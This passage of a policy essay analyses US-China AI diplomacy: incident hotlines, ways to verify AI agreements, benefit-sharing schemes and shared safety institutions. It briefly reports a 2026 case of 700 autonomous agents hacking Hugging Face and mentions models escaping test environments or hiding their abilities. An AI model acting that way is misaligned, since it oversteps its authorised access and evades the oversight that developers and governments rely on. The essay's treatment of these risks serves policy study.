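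This difference matters to a rival because a president who rejects all strong regulation could hardly agree to limits that inspectors might check, whereas one who rejects only global rules could still make a deal with Beijing. The military pledge that Bessent described the following day fits a rejection of only global rules better, because it involved just the two countries. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

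On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had also tightened its chip controls, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that "remote access has been curtailed" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A Chinese official would probably give the chip limits more weight than the talks, because the limits lose American companies business while a dialogue requires Washington to give up almost nothing. Bessent argued that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, since both countries would suffer from a war that a machine started. Keeping chips off the agenda made the talks easier to hold, but it left out the measure that Chinese analysts most often cite as evidence of hostile intent. Analysts interviewed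 for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente.

### What a crisis channel can do

A channel for handling incidents can be useful even if neither side trusts the other's long-term aims. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack. Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who says such a channel rests on shared vulnerabilities, not trust. He wants named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents.

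Two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts published more detailed proposals that September, described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" that would keep the two governments from using the term for very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

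Getting Chinese officials to answer may be the hardest problem. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A cyber incident between automated systems could escalate in minutes, so for the channel to work, Xi would have to authorise junior officials in advance to confirm basic facts.

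Companies would also have to take part, since they are likely to notice first when their agents go wrong. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers their absence a gap in the plan. Even a prompt alert would not prove that an incident was an accident, since an attacker could make the same claim. The sender could make its alert more believable by shutting down the agents involved and handing over their logs.

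### How each side could check an agreement

Verification means technical or inspection methods by which one side checks that the other keeps an agreement. It can raise a rival's trust, as in the Bayesian example, and it can also lower the amount of trust the rival needs. Suppose that being left behind has a payoff of −10. If inspectors discover a secret race in time, with probability *v*, the rival can join the race and get 2 instead. Being cheated then has an expected payoff of:

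−10(1 − *v*) + 2*v* = 12*v* − 10

With *v* at 0.8, this comes to −0.4, and the threshold for holding back falls from 0.92 to about 0.71, so a rival whose trust had reached 0.77 would hold back. It would do so for any *v* above about 0.72, which means verification can succeed even if it misses a quarter of violations.

As of December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits AI training, so these methods have nothing to verify yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need little or no consent from those that need access or special hardware. The table lists the main candidate methods.

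| Method | What it can detect | How a state could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registration and location** | Missing chips, or large numbers moved to undeclared sites | Use chips that never entered the register | Sales records and basic location software exist; no shared register |
| **On-chip mechanisms** | How heavily chips are used, and possibly which training they did | Tamper with the chips or use older ones | Some security features exist; full training checks are still research |
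| **Inspection** | Undeclared equipment and false records | Hide a site or move work between visits | Familiar from nuclear treaties; no AI inspectorate or agreed procedures |
| **Power monitoring** | Large undeclared sites and changes in activity | Spread work over smaller sites or disguise its pattern | Usable now, but weak on purpose |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secret projects, intentions and false records | Keep teams small and punish leaks | Usable now, but unreliable |

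A register of advanced chips is feasible because so few factories make them, but it would depend on China declaring Huawei's output and on both sides accounting for chips sold years ago. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A cheat can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so the test can confirm that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. The test also relies on the chip's identifying code staying secret.

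Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. China may not welcome it. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking in exported chips. Chinese officials can see a device meant for verification as a way for Washington to disable their chips, particularly if only Americans control it.

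On-chip records could reveal a training run larger than an agreement allowed, as well as a chip's location. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stages to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. This would not work on chips without the feature, and engineers would still have to protect it from tampering by owners who can open the hardware.

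Power use gives a rougher picture. A hundred thousand H100 chips need about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is hard to hide from anyone with satellite images or grid data. Large training runs can also make power use swing sharply as thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, while power use from serving ordinary users changes more gradually. But batteries can smooth out those swings, and power use doesn't show whether a model is learning to design medicines or weapons.

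Employees know things that sensors can't record. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of the site's interior, and Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. People working on AI could reveal a secret project in the same way, but China punishes leaks more harshly than the United States and has less press freedom. Beijing would therefore probably learn more from American whistleblowers than Washington would from Chinese ones.

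Three independent methods that each caught a violation 35 per cent of the time would together catch about 73 per cent of violations, just enough in the example. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a hidden data centre full of unregistered chips could defeat several at once. They would also help little in verifying the pledge Bessent described, because a military can add or remove a human decision by changing its software and procedures.

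### When openness helps a thief or an attacker

Information that reassures a rival can also help it steal or attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state being watched. If inspectors need more access than that state can safely give, the two sides cannot agree even if both would prefer fewer weapons.

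Iraq's experience in the 1990s gives states a reason to worry that inspections will be used for spying. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover in the UN teams searching for Iraqi weapons. A month earlier, American and British forces had bombed Iraq, including sites that belonged to Saddam Hussein's security services. The Soviet Union had similar fears when the Baruch Plan asked it to begin by revealing its uranium.

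The bloc would worry most about theft, because inspectors inside an American data centre could learn how its owners connect chips, protect weights and train models efficiently. China would worry more about attack, since precise records of each site's location, power supply and activity would help Washington plan the kind of strikes that Jacob Stokes wants it to consider. Even exchanging testing methods carries some risk, because a good test of whether a model can break into networks also reveals what its developers know about doing so.

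Other treaties offer ways to limit what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. AI developers could keep their weights secret but give inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later check that a developer had not replaced the model. They would need equipment that both sides trusted, perhaps built jointly or chosen at random from identical machines, with another kept back for examination.

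These techniques could make an agreement possible by reducing the access that inspectors need. They would do less to protect data centres from physical attack, because inspectors must still know where the sites are, although satellites have already found many of the largest ones. The two governments could start by sharing information that helps verification but is less useful to a thief, such as the total number of chips at sites already visible from space. If they exchanged these figures on the same day, neither would have to disclose its own first.

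## Reassurance through shared benefits and shared institutions

Inspections can show a rival what the bloc is doing today, but not what it would do after winning. Some advocates therefore also want to make losing less harmful, by sharing what AI produces or giving other countries a say over it. Third countries might join for a share of the benefits, but China and Russia also have to consider whether their governments would survive.

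### What third countries and rivals want

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write that a leading country could share the resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money. They calculated that moderate use of an advanced model, at about $18 a month in early 2025, came to 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Cheap Chinese models have since made price less of an obstacle, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access and could use neither side's models.

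Third countries also have reason to doubt that rich ones will pay. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donors exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Participants at a 2024 Washington roundtable, summarised by Aspen Digital, wanted the United States to back its promises with tangible benefits, such as support for local innovation hubs, and to treat partners as equals. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the US-China rivalry strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. This can help third countries, because each power has to improve on the other's offer.

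China has its own models, so cheap access to American ones is worth much less to it. Suppose Chinese leaders value a share of AI profits at 20 and losing power at −1,000. If they see a 5 per cent chance that a dominant bloc would overthrow them, their expected loss is 50, more than the share is worth to them. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is only 10, and the same share outweighs it. The bloc would probably gain more by reducing their fear of being overthrown than by offering a larger share.

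*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, uses the term "power-sharing" for concessions that change the balance between giver and recipient, such as a say over how the leading models are used. It argues that China might demand such concessions before it stopped developing its most advanced AI, because otherwise the United States could break its word and leave China with little.

### What the main offers contain

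The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It proposes a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The table compares it with the offers that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and O'Keefe made in 2024.

| Offer | What the giver shares | Condition | What binds the giver after it wins |
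|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's entente** | A share of AI's benefits | Support for the coalition's promotion of democracy; adversaries stop competing | Nothing specified |
| **Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*** | Peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere | China accepts safety and non-proliferation rules once it cannot win | Nothing specified |
| **O'Keefe** | Subsidised models, computing power to run them, training or cash | Members regulate frontier AI and help keep high-risk systems from non-members | Possible procedures to check powerful members |
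| **Forethought** | Profits, access to models, trade in AI products and a pledge to respect sovereignty | No very large training runs without permission and no attacks on members | Votes, kill switches and divided model weights, mostly in allied hands |

O'Keefe worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. The giver can avoid this by instead offering access over the internet, which it can cut off at any time. But that also makes this access a poor guarantee for the recipient. Washington's temporary ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can be lost.

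Dennis and colleagues describe how sharing could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could wait until a country's hospitals and ministries depended on its models, then threaten to withdraw them. Money already given is harder to take back than access to models, and the recipient can spend it on things other than AI.

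Sharing technology with a rival can also make a race worse, because a trailing state that gets close enough to think it can win may start racing when it would otherwise have given up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing specialised models, older generations of general ones, or technology that mainly helps defenders, such as protection against biological weapons. As a precedent, the United States gives other countries, including China, data on satellite paths to help prevent collisions.

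Aschenbrenner's offer does the least to reassure a rival. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that fell months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break the treaty first. The United States would be similarly tempted to break its own promise of non-interference.

### What Atoms for Peace achieved

O'Keefe's model is Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it never became the large fuel bank he had described. The United States gave most of its help through agreements with individual countries. It trained foreign scientists, released reactor research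 and supplied research reactors to countries including Iran, Israel and Pakistan.

Many third countries welcomed this help. It also helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. These benefits probably made the treaty easier to accept, although American and Soviet security guarantees and pressure mattered too.

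Atoms for Peace did little to reassure the Soviet Union. The American stockpile grew from just over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, so Moscow could see that sharing reactors did not mean military restraint. In 1954 Molotov warned US secretary of state John Foster Dulles that the plan would spread material for bombs. Dulles did not understand the objection until his advisers explained that Molotov was right. The Soviet Union later joined the International Atomic Energy Agency anyway and gave reactors to friendly countries, including China.

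India proved the warning correct. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, after India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The promise had not explicitly ruled out such a test, and neither supplier could take back the plutonium or the knowledge.

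Political scientists disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argued that civilian programmes also bring foreign scrutiny and make sanctions more painful, which discourages governments from building a bomb.

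For AI, the closest equivalents of CIRUS are chips, model weights and training methods, because a recipient can use them to build something the giver did not intend. Giving a hospital access to a diagnostic model is more like sending it medical isotopes. But the most useful models are general-purpose, so it is harder to distinguish safe sharing from risky sharing than it was with isotopes. Google DeepMind (2023) recognised the tension between sharing AI's benefits and keeping dangerous technology from spreading.

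### Promises not to conquer or overthrow

The bloc could address fears about survival by promising not to use a lead in AI for conquest or regime change. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that countries outside the first AGI project should receive credible reassurance about their sovereignty, because the project might become a world government in practice.

RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) proposed a more general form of restraint. According to The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy*, it urged the two countries to accept each other's political legitimacy and nuclear deterrents, and to moderate their efforts to undermine each other. RAND withdrew the report within a couple of days "for further review". A Chinese analyst might conclude that even these proposals were too controversial in Washington, though RAND may have had other reasons.

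Rivals also know what has happened to weaker states that relied on promises. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, abandoned his nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow him. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the United States attacked Iran weeks later. None of these countries had nuclear weapons when it was attacked, so Beijing and Moscow have good reason to trust their arsenals more than an American pledge.

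To ease the commitment problem that comes with growing power, *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a state could put something valuable in escrow, meaning that a third party would hold it and hand it over if the state broke the agreement. Let *B* be the value of this bond, *e* the probability that the third party could enforce the penalty, and *G* the gain from breaking the promise. The state has a reason to keep its word only if:

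*eB* > *G*

The table uses illustrative numbers.

| Stage | *B* | *e* | *eB* | *G* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large lead | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 20 | Keeps the promise |
| After a decisive advantage | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 80 | Breaks it |

In the second case the bond would have to be worth more than 400. The essay also proposes small, reversible steps. China might halt its most advanced AI work but keep its laboratories intact, so it could restart if the United States cheated. This would help early on, but restarting would be little use against an opponent already far ahead. The essay acknowledges that the usual ways of making promises credible may fail near a decisive advantage.

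### Ways to limit what the winner can do

Forethought therefore proposes dividing control before anyone wins. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project's equity and could take ordinary decisions alone. Eight other founders, all American allies, would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or setting the rules the AI must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

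This arrangement restrains Washington, but it does not give China a veto. If China bought all the equity on sale and added its part of the 10 per cent, it would have about 24 per cent, less than the third it would need to block a major decision. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to approve a major decision on their own. They would also hold the kill switches for the data centres and, if engineers can make this work, separate parts of the encrypted model weights. China would therefore have to rely on countries such as Canada and Japan to stop an American project for its sake.

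The founders would also have great influence over which outside countries qualified for the benefits. Deciding whether a country is in good standing would count as a major decision, so the United States could not expel China alone, but it could stop the others from readmitting it. The treaty would be temporary because Forethought wants to avoid fixing important choices too early. Permanent arrangements would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A rival might notice that the sovereignty pledge would come up for renegotiation just when the project was strongest.

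Intelsat's history gives some support to both views. Its American member began in 1964 with 61 per cent of the votes, but the permanent agreement of 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent, so the United States gave up its majority in a technology it had led. The Soviet Union, however, stayed out and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, with eight other socialist states in 1971. Owning satellites also never gave a country the chance to disarm all others, so Washington risked much less by sharing control of them than it would by sharing control of superintelligence.

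*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes making the rival a co-owner of a laboratory backed by both governments. China would then know far more about the leading project and share in its success. But each side would fear that the other might seize the data centres or copy the weights, and the host country would have the better chance of doing so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research, while people keep access to current, safe AI. If it worked, there would be no winner to restrain, but the agreement would depend heavily on verification.

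A treaty or an American law against using AI to overthrow foreign governments could slow a president down, since one who ignored it could face opposition in Congress and the courts. But a later Congress can repeal a law, and presidents have left treaties. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required only six months' notice. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that developers could also train the leading model to refuse orders to overthrow a foreign government. Whoever held the weights could probably retrain the model, however, so a rival would need some way to check that nobody had.

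China and Russia's best protection against conquest may be their own ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack. If they keep that ability, they need to trust the bloc's intentions less. The bloc could help preserve it by limiting missile defences, staying out of their nuclear command networks and not using AI to track their nuclear-armed submarines and mobile launchers. But the United States has long avoided formally accepting that it and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, and its planned Golden Dome system would expand missile defences.

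Such restraint would be hard to verify, because the sensors that find a nuclear-armed submarine can also find an ordinary one. Japan and Taiwan might also worry that a more secure China would take more risks against them. But American cities are already exposed to Chinese missiles, so the United States would mostly be giving up the hope of ending that exposure. A secure deterrent would still not protect the Communist Party from domestic unrest. Even if the bloc left China's missiles alone, Amodei's plan to get uncensored information past Chinese controls would look like an attempt at regime change.

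### Who sits in the shared institutions

Rivals have a place in some of the bodies that study AI's dangers.

| Body | Who takes part | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International network of AI safety institutes** | Founded in 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Not a founder | Not a founder |
| **International AI Safety Report** | Independent scientists, advised by experts whom about 30 countries and several international organisations nominate | Nominated an adviser | No adviser |
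| **UN scientific panel on AI** | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Two experts | One expert |
| **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** | Open to all UN members | Can take part | Can take part |
| **International Dialogues on AI Safety** | Senior scientists, mainly from China, North America and Europe | Central role | No prominent role |

The network compares methods for testing advanced models. In December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The association links existing universities and research institutes and gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to. It arguably meets the condition that Zelikow and colleagues set for admitting China to their wider circle of AI producers.

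The United States has given the broader bodies limited support. It supported the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, but not the second in February 2026. That month the UN General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Washington considered the panel an overreach by the UN, though two Americans sit on it. Ukraine abstained because the list included Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert from the state-owned bank Sber.

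The General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Xinhua reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of WAICO, also in July 2026, that "every nation needs a seat at the table". China can therefore present itself as the supporter of inclusive institutions while the United States leads the network that China is not in.

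The scientists' dialogues have no official authority, so participants can speak more freely. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has met Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao in these dialogues since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Governments have not adopted these as binding rules.

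### Whether to bring rivals in

One reason to include rivals is that each side could learn from the other's accidents. In 1975 an accident at a Leningrad reactor exposed weaknesses in its design, but Soviet secrecy kept the lesson from the operators at Chernobyl, who ran reactors of the same type. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from East and West founded an association that shares accident reports and sends experts to inspect members' plants. AI developers could likewise warn one another if a model learned to escape a test environment or hide its abilities. Participants at the London roundtable described by Aspen Digital suggested finding "common cause" with China on AI safety.

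Common tests would also give governments a shared basis for judging danger. British and American institutes can examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot publishes its models, but Chinese testers cannot study closed American models in the same depth. If China and the United States each ran an agreed test on their own systems, they could at least argue about results from the same test. Each could write half the questions and keep them secret until the test, so that developers could not train a model to pass.

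Critics reply that shared tests can give away hacking methods, and that the results show where a country's models are weak. This is a strong reason to keep rivals out of the inner circle for coalition defence that Zelikow and colleagues describe, but a weaker reason to refuse them accident reports. The two sides could tell each other what went wrong and how to prevent it without describing the method of attack.

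Others fear that shared institutions would cause delay. Forethought warns that a UN project to build AGI might be blocked in the Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes. That risk applies to a body that has to approve training runs or punish violations, but a scientific panel only publishes findings, and the bloc can act without waiting for them.

The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese officials may try to define politically unwelcome answers as unsafe, and a joint institution could give that definition some respectability. Members could reduce the risk by limiting common tests to dangers that both sides recognise, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Even if China were kept out, it could now promote its views through WAICO, where the United States has no vote.

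Russia has no frontier developer whose accident reports or test results would teach other countries much, and its war in Ukraine makes its participation harder for many governments to accept. But its nuclear forces could start a catastrophe if an AI system gave them a false warning or broke into their command network. The bloc therefore has strong reason to include Russia in talks on military AI and nuclear command, even though it has little reason to seek Russian help in testing chatbots.
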